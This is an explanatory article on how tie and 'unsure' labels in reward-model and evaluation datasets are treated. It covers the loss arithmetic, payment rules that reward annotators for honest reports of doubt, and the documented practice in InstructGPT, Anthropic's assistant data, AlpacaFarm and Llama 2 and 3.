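# What happens to "unsure" labels in reward-model and evaluation datasets

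## What is an "unsure" label, and what can be done with it?

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgements of their answers. In the most common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and records which is better. This judgement is called a comparison. Developers collect many comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. AI systems now supply many of these judgements too, but Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive asset.

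An "unsure" label is an annotator's recorded report that they could not confidently pick the better of two responses. The responses may be equally good, or the annotator may lack the knowledge to judge them. Some annotation tools let people report this with a "tie" button, a "can't tell" button, a skip option or a confidence scale. Reward-model training needs a number for each comparison, so someone has to decide what number to assign to an unsure label or whether to drop the item.

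### How a comparison becomes a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. The standard assumption linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = s(d), where s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

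The function s is the logistic function. It gives 50% at d = 0, about 73% at d = 1, 88% at d = 2 and 98% at d = 4. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predicted probability fits the label. Let q be the target, the probability that the label assigns to A. For one comparison the loss is

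−q log s(d) − (1 − q) log s(−d)

An ordinary label is hard, meaning q is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. One of the two terms then drops out, which leaves the formula in most textbooks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. It adds that real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the annotator's expertise and disagreement about values, none of which a 0 or 1 records.

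The slope of the loss with respect to d is s(d) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where s(d) = q, and solving for d gives

d = ln(q / (1 − q))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the target. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) writes the Bradley–Terry model this way, with the log-odds of a preference equal to the difference in scores.

With a hard label for A (q = 1), the slope is negative at every d, so the loss has no minimum and the label pushes the scores apart without limit. The push weakens from 0.5 at d = 0 to 0.12 at d = 2 and 0.02 at d = 4. With a soft label meaning "A is probably better" (q = 0.7), the minimum lies at d = 0.85, and the label pulls a model at d = 2 back towards that value. With a tie (q = 0.5), the minimum lies at d = 0, so the label pulls together any two scores that differ. At d = 2 this pull is 0.38, about three times the push of a hard label for A.

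These are minima for one comparison in isolation. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, and Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. It is safer to read the targets as the direction in which training pushes the scores than as values the model will reach.

Comparisons are also used as test items. A developer holds some back from training and counts how often the reward model scores the annotator's chosen response higher. In another kind of test, people vote between responses from two AI models, and the models are ranked by their share of the votes. Doubt is a problem in both tests because a tie leaves no preferred response for the reward model to match and no winning model to credit.

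### What an annotator can report

The distinction between "these are equal" and "I cannot tell" goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought learning from human comparisons into modern deep learning. The researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors could pick a clip, click "tie" if the two looked about the same, or click "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

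One task was to keep a pendulum upright. Contractors were instructed to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. A contractor who sees two fallen pendulums has enough information to call the clips equal, but when the pendulum is out of view, one clip may be far better than the other without the contractor knowing. For the Atari games, contractors were also instructed to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused.

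Later forms often separate doubt from other judgments less clearly. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators chose between A, B, "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". Ties have their own label there, but an annotator might choose the fourth option either because they are certain that both responses are wrong or because they have no idea. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which documents a public dataset, offers "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless, and has annotators begin their explanation by stating that the two responses are equally unhelpful. Counting that label as doubt would be a mistake, because it records a firm judgment about quality.

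Many tools use a scale of preference strength instead of separate buttons. Lambert gives examples of a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that has no tie because its number of steps is even. Labels near the middle, such as "slightly better" or "negligibly better", are ambiguous. An annotator who chooses one may be quite sure that A is a little better, or may be unsure whether A is better at all.

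Some evidence suggests that weak preferences carry doubt. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged some pairs twice. They favoured the same side again in 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". The researchers then kept only the "much better" pairs for testing models. Participants repeated only 75 comparisons, and the percentages match 34 of 46 and 17 of 29, so the 15-point gap could be due to chance.

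When an annotator skips a question about tax law because she lacks the expertise, the skip reflects her own knowledge, and a tax lawyer might settle the item in a minute. A numerical confidence, such as "70% sure that A is better", shows which option the annotator favours and how sure she is. It can serve as q only if her 70% judgements turn out right about 70% of the time and she has reason to state them honestly, which depends partly on how she is paid.

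All of these are reports by one person, which are different from disagreement between people. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *Position* that if several annotators all select "tie", they share an indifference and do not disagree. Two people can also each be entirely sure and choose opposite responses. The paper cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which found that over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement, and that fewer than a quarter of those cases are due purely to annotation error.

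The loss function does not distinguish between these situations. If seven annotators in ten choose A, the average label is 0.7, the same target as one annotator's 70% confidence. If two confident annotators split, the average is 0.5, the same as a tie. Research on soft labels mostly starts with groups. For example, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, to be obtained from votes among several people or from an AI system's scores. Results from such labels do not necessarily apply to a single annotator's stated doubt.

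A single annotator can also be torn. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish pairs where the annotation principles conflict from pairs where no principle favours either response. They had an AI model apply 21 principles to two public safety datasets and found conflict in some 15 to 20% of pairs, though this figure depends on how the model read the principles. A tie button suits pairs where no principle favours either response, but it suits conflicts poorly because the responses differ in ways that matter and the annotator has no settled way to weigh those differences. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish incomparable options from roughly equivalent ones.

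### One batch, several treatments

Suppose a team receives 1,000 comparisons with one judgement on each: 700 clear choices, 200 ties and 100 cannot-judge reports. The table shows the training data each treatment would produce. The batch and the expert's verdicts in the last row are invented.

| Treatment | Items left | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label for every item | 1,000 | 700 choices and 300 guesses, all at 0 or 1 |
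| Discard all doubt | 700 | 700 at 0 or 1 |
| Soft label for ties, discard the rest | 900 | 700 at 0 or 1, 200 at 0.5 |
| Soft label for all doubt | 1,000 | 700 at 0 or 1, 300 at 0.5 |
| Lower weight for doubtful items | 1,000 | All at 0 or 1, with 300 counting for less |
| Routing of cannot-judge reports, soft label for ties | 985 | 760 at 0 or 1, 225 at 0.5 |

When all 1,000 items have hard labels, the usual reason is the design of the form. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset whose annotators had to choose, with no option to call two good responses equal. The 300 doubtful items then become forced guesses, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the 700 real choices. Labels may end up hard even when the form records strength of preference. Lambert observes that developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced it to a binary signal for training.

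The effect of a forced guess depends on how people guess. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that annotators with no tie option pick either response with equal probability. Because the loss is linear in q, the average of a loss with target 1 and a loss with target 0 is the loss with target 0.5. Over many similar pairs, random guesses therefore pull the scores together as recorded ties would, but with more noise. A pair labelled only once is still trained with a target of 0 or 1, chosen arbitrarily. If unsure annotators tend to favour the longer response, for example, their guesses no longer cancel out, and the reward model learns to prefer length.

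Discarding "unsure" labels is simple, and recent papers still do it. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties in both training and evaluation in its MultiPref experiments, although ties make up 26.32% of the annotations in the version it uses. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a fixed rule instead of an annotator to compare responses on one criterion after another. Dropping the ties cut 3,600 comparisons to 1,220 training pairs.

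The team with the invented batch would lose 30% of its items this way, and every pair that anyone had marked as equal. Buyl and colleagues suggest that few human datasets allow indifference because it seems to carry no useful information about the two responses. Christiano and colleagues held instead that ties give the reward model a good deal of information as long as they are not too common, and the arithmetic of the 0.5 target supports this view.

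Their own treatment is the third row of the table. They stored each judgement with a distribution over the two clips, which corresponds to q. They put all the probability on one clip for a choice, divided it equally for a tie, and left clip pairs marked "can't tell" out of the database. They accounted for carelessness separately, by assuming a 10% chance that any response was random. In their experiments, they removed other components of the method one at a time, including the clip selection method and the use of several reward models together, but they never varied the handling of ties, so the paper does not show that this arrangement is the best one.

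Also giving the 100 cannot-judge reports a target of 0.5 would keep every item, but it would label the two responses in each as equally good, which nobody reported. If an annotator cannot follow either of two mathematical proofs, one valid and one broken, a target of 0.5 trains the reward model to score them similarly, as if validity made no difference.

A weight, by contrast, multiplies the loss for one comparison, and so multiplies the slope, but leaves the minimum where it was. A hard label with a weight of 0.3 still pushes the scores apart without limit, but with 30% of the force. If all 300 doubtful items had this weight, they would count for as much as 90 ordinary ones. But weighting requires a hard label, so the team would have to ask its unsure annotators which way they lean, and those who lean neither way would be forced to guess.

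Routing sends an item to another judge, usually an expert. It makes most sense for the cannot-judge reports, since a second opinion on two equal responses will mostly confirm that they are equal. In the last row of the table, the expert finds a winner in 60 of the 100 items, calls 25 ties and cannot judge the other 15, so the team pays for 100 expert judgements and gets 85 usable labels. The public record only partly covers which treatments the large developers apply, and Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process.

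If the same batch were used to compare two AI models, X and Y, the handling of unsure labels could change the result. Suppose X won 400 of the 700 clear choices. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines three ways of counting ties: dropping them, giving half a vote to each side, and counting them against the model listed first. With the cannot-judge reports left out, X would score 57.1%, 55.6% or 44.4%, respectively. The paper drops ties in its main analysis and describes the resulting estimates as optimistic, because ties are most common between models of similar quality, where a difference is hardest to detect.

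## How can annotators be paid to report doubt honestly?

Suppose an annotator earns a fixed fee for each comparison she completes and nothing for one she skips. When she is unsure, she will guess, because a guess earns as much as a careful judgement. If skips earn the same fee and nobody checks the answers, she can earn money fastest by skipping everything. In both cases, an unsure label is weak evidence of how confident she was.

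Researchers have designed payment rules that make skipping worthwhile only when an annotator's confidence is below a payment threshold, T, that the developer picks in advance. Confidence here means her own estimate of the chance that her best answer is right. If T is 0.75 and the rule works as intended, a skip means that she was less than 75% sure. Without such a rule, annotators decide for themselves how unsure they must be to skip, so one may skip when she is 55% sure and another when she is 80% sure.

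### The multiplicative rule

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, proposed a rule for online workers who label images or transcribe text. The requester, meaning whoever posts the work, mixes G gold questions at random into the task. The requester already knows the answers to these questions, and the worker cannot tell which ones they are. Her bonus depends only on them. It begins at a starting amount. Each gold question she answers correctly multiplies it by 1/T, each one she skips leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. If M is the largest possible bonus and C is the number of right answers, then

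bonus = M × T^(G − C) if no answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the worker's confidence on one question is p. If she answers, she has a chance p of multiplying her bonus by 1/T and a chance 1 − p of losing it, so her expected bonus is multiplied by p/T. Skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises her expected bonus when p is above T and lowers it when p is below T. Shah and Zhou assume that her confidence on one question is independent of her confidence on the others, so she can decide each question separately. When she does answer, she does best to give the answer she thinks most likely, since it has the highest p.

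Suppose T is 0.75, there are three gold questions, and the maximum bonus is $6.40. The bonus starts at $2.70, and each right answer raises it by a third, to $3.60, then $4.80, then $6.40. Suppose also that an annotator's confidence on the three questions is 90%, 80% and 60%.

| Questions she answers | Bonus if all her answers are right | Chance of that | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.70 | 100% | $2.70 |
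| The 90% question | $3.60 | 90% | $3.24 |
| The 90% and 80% questions | $4.80 | 72% | $3.46 |
| All three | $6.40 | 43% | $2.76 |

The annotator does best by skipping only the question she is less than 75% confident about. Since any question might be a gold one, the same reasoning applies to every question in the task.

A developer who wants annotators to report doubt when comparing two responses has to set T above 0.5. The version that gave the paper its title sets T at 0.5, so each right answer doubles the bonus. That suits a question with ten options, where a worker's best guess may have a 20% chance of being right. With only two options, confidence in the better guess is never below 0.5. At T = 0.5, an annotator with no idea loses nothing on average by guessing, and one with a slight leaning gains by answering. In Shah and Zhou's one yes/no task, a right answer multiplied the bonus by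 1.5, so T was about 0.67.

Many other rules would also reward honest skipping. Shah and Zhou add a condition they call "no free lunch", which requires that a worker receive the minimum payment if she answers every gold question she attempts incorrectly. They prove that the multiplicative rule is the only one that satisfies this condition and always rewards honest skipping.

The proof rests on the fact that a worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping. Whatever happens on the other questions, this requires

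T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose a worker gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest. Under "no free lunch" she receives the minimum payment, which can be taken as zero. If she instead answers one of the skipped questions, the average of her payments for a right and a wrong answer, weighted by T and 1 − T, must still be zero. Payments cannot be negative, so both must be zero. Repeating this step shows that one wrong answer anywhere removes the whole bonus. The equation then reduces to "pay if right = (pay if skipped) / T", which is the multiplicative rule.

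This seemingly mild condition leads to a severe rule, which has the benefit that random guessers earn very little. In the example above, a worker who guesses on all three gold questions can expect $0.80. However, a worker who skips everything still collects $2.70 without contributing a label. Shah and Zhou show that the requester must pay her something, because if skipping everything earned nothing, a worker who was unsure of every question would do better to guess. The requester can reduce the amount by adding gold questions. With ten, skipping everything would earn 5.6% of the maximum, compared with 42% with three.

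All of this assumes that workers care only about their average earnings. Shah and Zhou defend this assumption by arguing that workers do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so luck evens out. An annotator on a longer and better-paid job may be more cautious. For example, if her satisfaction with a bonus grows with its square root, answering multiplies her expected satisfaction by p/√T, and at T = 0.75 she skips every item on which her confidence is below 87%. She would then skip items across a wider range of doubt than the developer intended. Shah and Zhou extend their results to such workers, but a requester who wants to correct for caution has to know how each worker values money.

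### The additive rule and the cost of skips

A requester who gives up the "no free lunch" condition can score each answer separately and add up the scores. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) describes such a rule. A worker earns T for an unsure label. For an ordinary label, she earns 1 if it matches the majority vote of all the workers who labelled the item, and 0 otherwise. A worker with confidence c expects to earn c by answering and T by choosing "unsure", so again she answers only when c is above T.

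The additive rule is less severe, since one mistake costs only the payment for that item, but it pays more to people who do no work. Shah and Zhou compare the two rules using gold questions for both. With the same three gold questions and $6.40 maximum, a random guesser would earn $3.20 on average under the additive rule, and someone who skips everything would receive $4.80.

Skips use up money without producing labels, so an unsure option can make accurate labels more expensive. Ding and Zhou work out when it makes them cheaper. They assume that each worker who sees an item costs one unit, whether she labels it or skips it, and that the requester goes by the majority vote. Let μ be the workers' average ability, meaning the probability that a label is correct. Without an unsure option, their bound on the number of workers needed for a given reliability grows roughly in proportion to

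1 / (2μ − 1)²

Now suppose that only workers whose ability is at least T provide labels, and that they make up a share η of the crowd. The corresponding expression is

1 / ((2T − 1)² η)

If average ability is 60% and T is 0.75, the second expression is smaller when more than 16% of workers reach the threshold. If average ability is 70%, more than 64% must reach it. These figures are rough because the expressions leave out constants and come from upper bounds on the cost, but they show that the option is most useful when a mostly unreliable crowd contains a reliable minority. The threshold given by Ding and Zhou's formula also rises with the spread of ability. It ranges from about 0.68 to 0.79 for the simulated crowds in their experiments, which have an average ability of 52%.

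Shah and Zhou's simulations follow the same pattern. In a reply to reviewers at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, they reported results for majority votes of five workers with T at 0.75. Letting unsure workers skip reduced the error by 86% when each worker was either certain or guessing blindly, but by only 9% when confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

Ding and Zhou's bound depends on workers' true ability, but workers decide whether to skip a question based on their own confidence. Ding and Zhou therefore assume that confident workers tend to be able, and suggest first giving each worker a short test on gold questions. Their experiments use only synthetic data, so they do not test this assumption on people.

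Their model also treats all items as equally difficult, so workers are unsure only because they lack skill. This fits comparisons of AI responses poorly, because skilled annotators will also be unsure when two responses are equally good. Recruiting more of them then adds to the cost without producing a winner.

### Asking for a number

A skip shows only that a worker's confidence is below T, so a requester who wants to learn more can offer several levels of confidence. In Shah and Zhou's version for the yes/no task, "absolutely sure" multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if the answer was right and by 0 if it was wrong. A lower level, such as "moderately sure", multiplied it by 1.4 if right and 0.5 if wrong, and "I don't know" left it unchanged. A worker maximizes the expected bonus by choosing "I don't know" below about 56% confidence, the lower level from there to about 83%, and "absolutely sure"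 above that.

A quadratic scoring rule goes further and rewards an exact percentage. It dates back to a method that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Suppose an annotator picks a response and states a confidence r. She earns 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if her choice is right and 1 − r² dollars if it is wrong. If her real confidence is p, her expected payment is

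1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

The slope of her expected payment with respect to r is 2(p − r), so the payment rises until r reaches p and falls after that. She expects to earn the most by reporting her true confidence, r = p. If she is 70% sure, she expects 79 cents for reporting 70%, 75 cents for reporting 50%, and 70 cents for claiming certainty.

The loss from a false report is (p − r)², so small distortions cost little. A worker who believes 70% but reports 80% loses one cent of a possible dollar. A report of 50% also earns 75 cents whatever the outcome, which leaves only 25 cents to reward work. The requester could rescale the payments so that 50% earned nothing, but would then have to charge workers for confident mistakes, and Shah and Zhou note that crowdsourcing platforms do not allow penalties.

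They also prefer a few confidence levels to an exact number, because psychological research suggests that people are more comfortable giving coarse answers. Even an honest percentage may be inaccurate if the annotator misjudges her own reliability.

### What happened when workers used the rule

Shah and Zhou tested their rules between June and October 2013 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In nine tasks, workers identified the Golden Gate Bridge, dog breeds, flags, textures and heads of government, and transcribed number plates, audio clips and two blurry texts. Each task had three versions: an ordinary one that paid a fixed sum for each correct gold answer, one with a skip option and the multiplicative rule, and one with confidence levels. Thirty-five workers completed each version of each task, for a total of 945 worker-tasks.

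Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower. *Double or Nothing* plots the error rates without giving the numbers, but slides for a talk of the same title give them for three tasks.

| Task | Questions | Gold questions | Share answered "I don't know" | Relative reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 21 | 3 | 20% | 75% |
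| Dog breeds | 85 | 7 | 25% | 60% |
| Text transcription | 12 | 2 | 25% | 50% |

Workers who can skip questions make fewer errors on the ones they attempt partly because they skip the hard ones. Shah and Zhou therefore also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. The votes from the skip version were still more accurate in most cases, and in many the error fell by half or more, even though each question had fewer answers.

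It is less clear that the payment rule caused the improvement. A reviewer at NIPS objected that the experiments changed the form and the payment together, and thought the skip button was the most likely explanation. The instructions also told workers to mark "I'm not sure" when they were unsure, which may have had an effect. Shah and Zhou replied that they had run three further experiments with over 300 workers, comparing fixed and multiplicative payments on the same form. The data differed significantly in each experiment (p < 0.01), but the reply does not give the size or direction of the differences.

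Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. Workers spent only a few minutes under the rule, for small sums, and the researchers did not expect moderate changes in the bonus to alter the results much. Participants needed at least 95% of their past work approved, so the study is a weak test of how the rule affects people who guess at random. The results are good evidence that workers will use a skip option sensibly when the form and the instructions encourage it, but weaker evidence that they adjust their skipping to the value of T.

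### When there is no known answer

Every task in these experiments had a definite right answer, and Shah and Zhou limit their rule to such questions. Many comparisons of AI text have no definite right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that annotators may legitimately prefer different responses, so a mismatch with someone else's choice does not prove carelessness.

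One solution is to limit gold questions to pairs on which nearly everyone would agree. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) choose the pairs for which an existing reward model predicts a winner with the most certainty. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched the human labels over 90% of the time. They suggest that experts then check the selection. They also want the gold questions to look like ordinary ones, so that annotators treat both alike.

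They tried this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Annotators who answered all the gold questions correctly were more accurate on the other comparisons than those who missed at least one. The gap was wider than with conventional attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Gold questions can thus help identify careful annotators of AI text. But the study used binary labels, so it provides no evidence about paying people to report doubt.

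The multiplicative rule would work poorly with these gold questions because a single answer marked wrong loses the annotator her whole bonus. If one gold answer in twenty is wrong, an annotator who judges five gold questions perfectly still has a 23% chance of losing the bonus. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, and with 50 of them, even someone who was right 99% of the time would lose the bonus about 40% of the time. Their own scheme is more forgiving, since it pays a base salary plus a bonus to anyone whose estimated quality passes a test.

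The other problem is that the payment rule gives annotators more reason to report that they cannot judge a pair than to report a tie. An annotator who knows that gold questions have clear answers can infer that a pair she finds evenly balanced is probably not one of them. Her response is then unlikely to affect her bonus, so she has little to gain by skipping instead of guessing. She still has a reason to skip when she suspects that a clear answer exists but lacks the knowledge to find it, as with a mathematical proof she cannot follow. A developer could include gold pairs whose known answer is "tie", such as two paraphrases of the same response. A tie would then be scored as right or wrong like any other answer, and skipping would be reserved for annotators who cannot judge. Neither Shah and Zhou nor Liu and colleagues test this design.

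*How Humans Help LLMs* instead checks whether annotators are consistent with themselves. Liu and colleagues then study two contracts that base pay on the result. One gives a single bonus for passing a threshold, and the other raises pay linearly with measured quality. They compare both contracts with an ideal in which the company can observe quality directly. With n monitored items, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the linear contract, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract. In their model, a company that can monitor only a limited number of items therefore does better with the linear contract.

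Liu and colleagues' model does not distinguish honest doubt from carelessness. It assumes that a careful annotator prefers response A with some probability p that depends on the pair, while a careless one flips a coin. When p is 0.5, both are equally likely to choose either response. If a company repeats such a pair to check for consistency, a careful annotator who is unsure may give different answers and look careless. She could protect her pay by following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the longer response, but this would replace the doubt in her labels with a bias. Liu and colleagues leave feedback with more than two levels to future work.

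Peer prediction scores people against each other instead of against known answers. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) summarises the original method, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005. It pays a person according to how well her report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. If everyone shares the same prior beliefs and expects the others to be honest, honesty earns the most. Under simple agreement payments, such as Ding and Zhou's, workers who all choose the first response every time would earn more than careful workers, because every label matches the majority and earns the full payment. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that peer prediction has a similar problem, because uninformative strategies can pay at least as well as honesty when everyone adopts them.

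The method also requires what one annotator observes to be statistically related to what her peers report. Ties may meet this requirement, since two people who read equally good responses will often both notice that they are equal. A cannot-judge report is harder to reward because it may depend on a gap in one annotator's knowledge that is unrelated to what her peers see. Recent work in AI has applied peer prediction mainly to other problems. For example, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate language models, scoring a model's answers by how much they help another system predict other participants' answers. The paper's setting has no paid annotators, and its method gives no separate reward for admitting that one cannot judge.

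## Do reports of doubt reach training in the pipelines that have been documented?

Paying annotators to report doubt honestly makes sense only if the developer uses the reports. A search of public documents found no training pipeline that both paid for honest reports and used them, though undisclosed ones may exist. Shah and Zhou's workers could earn more by skipping questions they were unsure about, but they were labelling flags and dog breeds. In the two language-model projects whose pay is documented, annotators earned the same whether or not they reported doubt.

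Most of the detail dates from 2022 to 2024, when developers usually either deleted a doubtful comparison or trained on it as if the annotator had been sure. The search found only one project that trained on ties as ties. In those 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave ties a target of 0.5.

### Deleting ties and weak preferences

InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, was an early language model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about their training data, summarises how OpenAI collected comparisons to train its reward model. Annotators saw four to nine responses to the same prompt, scored each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged them to record a tie when two responses seemed similar in quality. It then split each ranking into pairs and dropped the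 tied ones.

Dropping a tie loses a smaller share of the data when the annotator ranks several responses than when they compare only two. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so six responses give 15. If the annotator ties the best two, the developer loses one pair and keeps 14, whereas dropping a tie between two responses shown alone leaves none. The remaining pairs also give the reward model indirect evidence that the tied responses are similar, because both beat the same four others.

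Some of the ties may have come from the form rather than from doubt. Chalkidis describes the ranking as 1 to 5. An annotator who sorts nine responses into five ranks must tie at least four of the 36 pairs, even if she can tell all nine responses apart.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes comparisons collected for the AI company Anthropic. Workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and they continued the conversation with the one they chose. In one task they chose the more helpful response, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. They used a row of buttons to show how strongly they preferred the chosen response.

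Bai and colleagues gave workers no tie button. The detailed instructions for the helpfulness task asked workers to click a small button near the middle if the responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. The stated purpose was to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison with the weakest available preference and gave all the others hard labels of equal weight. Clicking one of the buttons nearest the middle therefore discarded the comparison, although each button was still labelled A or B.

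This arrangement suits workers who think two responses are equally good better than it suits workers who lack the knowledge to judge them. Bai and colleagues told workers to be suspicious of factual claims but did not expect them to check many, and found that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A worker who did not notice that a link was invented had no reason to report doubt, and if she indicated a strong preference, the comparison entered the data at full weight.

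The datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons, but Bai and colleagues do not say how many they excluded. They tested whether the reward model's predicted probabilities matched the workers' choices, and found a very good match for a model trained only on the helpfulness data. They took this as a reason to trust the scores as rewards in later training. But the test comparisons came from the same datasets, which no longer contained the weakest preferences, so the test provides little evidence about pairs that workers found equal, for which an accurate model should predict about 50%.

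Such pairs probably become more common as models improve. Bai and colleagues expected the best responses to become harder to identify as quality rose, and their reward model was less accurate when both responses had high scores.

Late in the project, some workers could also edit one of the two responses. Anthropic then stored a comparison between the edited and original versions, assuming the edit was better, and did not store the worker's choice between the two original responses. This can replace a pair that has no clear winner with one that does, though Bai and colleagues do not present it as a remedy for doubt. Editing affected less than 10% of the data from that stage.

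### Training on weak preferences as ordinary choices

AlpacaFarm (2023) is a simulator that uses AI systems in place of human annotators so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. To check it against real people, its builders collected comparisons from 16 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The form had four options, since workers could mark either response as "better" or "slightly better". Under the guidelines, workers could choose "slightly better" when the difference was unclear, or when both responses were wrong and similar, but they were supposed to use it as little as possible.

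Workers still used this label for about 18% of comparisons. This figure does not measure doubt directly, because it includes comparisons where workers were sure of a small difference and misses those where they were unsure but followed the guidelines and chose "better". The builders trained on all these labels as ordinary choices, but they published the original four-level labels, so other researchers can try another treatment. Nobody can do this with the comparisons that Anthropic excluded from its datasets.

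The simulator also suggests how guessed labels can affect training. It randomly reversed the AI annotators' choices 25% of the time, which is equivalent to replacing half of the labels with coin flips. Language models trained against the resulting reward model improved at first, then got worse as training pushed its scores higher. The same happened with human labels, but not with a single, highly consistent AI annotator or when only 17.5% of the choices were reversed. The reversals fell on clear and close pairs alike, so the experiment does not show how much of the decline came from the close ones.

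Meta's Llama 2 project was far larger, with 1,418,091 comparisons made in 14 weekly batches (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Each annotator wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label covers both a tiny preference and doubt, and annotators who used it still had to choose a response.

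Touvron and colleagues converted every comparison into a chosen and a rejected response. They used the ratings to set a margin in the loss, but the margin for "negligibly better / unsure" was zero, so the reward model learned from these comparisons as ordinary hard labels. They kept these comparisons even though they left out safety comparisons in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they assumed that people would think the safe one better.

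The share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Touvron and colleagues plot this change but give no percentages in the text. They attribute it to the model's improving responses, which meant that annotators more often had to choose between two equally good ones.

Over the same period, Meta moved from asking for simple prompts to more complex ones, collected more long conversations, and brought in new annotators, so some of the growth may have come from annotators who found the responses harder to judge. The combined label doesn't show whether annotators thought two responses were equally good or couldn't tell which was better, even though a target of 0.5 suits only the first case and the second is better sent to an expert.

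The growth in reported doubt matters more because the later batches were much larger. The first contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356. The last three supplied 45% of the total, so the dataset drew disproportionately on the period when annotators reported the most doubt. The finished reward models agreed with the annotators on about 55% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, little better than chance.

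Meta also added public data, including Anthropic's. Anthropic had removed the weakest preferences from its data and Meta had kept them in its own, so the training mixture combined both approaches. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from adding the public datasets, but that finding concerns the datasets as a whole and does not show whether removing or keeping weak preferences was better.

### From keeping everything to keeping half the scale

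For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta again had annotators rate their preference on four levels, but the lowest level was now "marginally better" and no longer included the word "unsure". Meta used only comparisons rated "better" or "significantly better", both to train its reward model and for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. As Chalkidis notes, Meta described this as "filtering out samples with similar responses".

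If annotators spread 1,000 comparisons evenly over four levels of preference strength, Anthropic's 2022 rule would keep 750, the Llama 3 rule would keep 500, and the Llama 2 and AlpacaFarm treatments would keep all 1,000. Real annotators do not spread their ratings evenly. If weak preferences become more common as models improve, the Llama 3 rule will discard a larger share of each new batch.

Some of Meta's other choices may have worked against this. Annotators compared responses from two different models, sometimes trained on different data, and Meta made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved. Annotators could also edit the response they had chosen or prompt the model to improve it, so some items had three ranked responses, with the edited version first. As in Anthropic's project, an edit could supply a clear preference where the original pair had none.

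Discarding two of the four levels also removes preferences that were small but certain. If two answers to a medical question are both correct and one explains the dosage a little more clearly, an annotator may be sure that the clearer answer is slightly better. Once a model rarely makes large mistakes, these small differences make up more of what it has left to learn. When Meta changed its rule, it also changed the models, the prompts and the rest of the training, so the change is not evidence that discarding works better.

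### Forms without a tie, and a label that survives

Some datasets, such as the one behind *HelpSteer2-Preference*, contain no ties to delete because annotators could not choose one. That dataset's annotators did rate how strongly they preferred one response, and the researchers got their best Bradley–Terry results with a loss that used these ratings.

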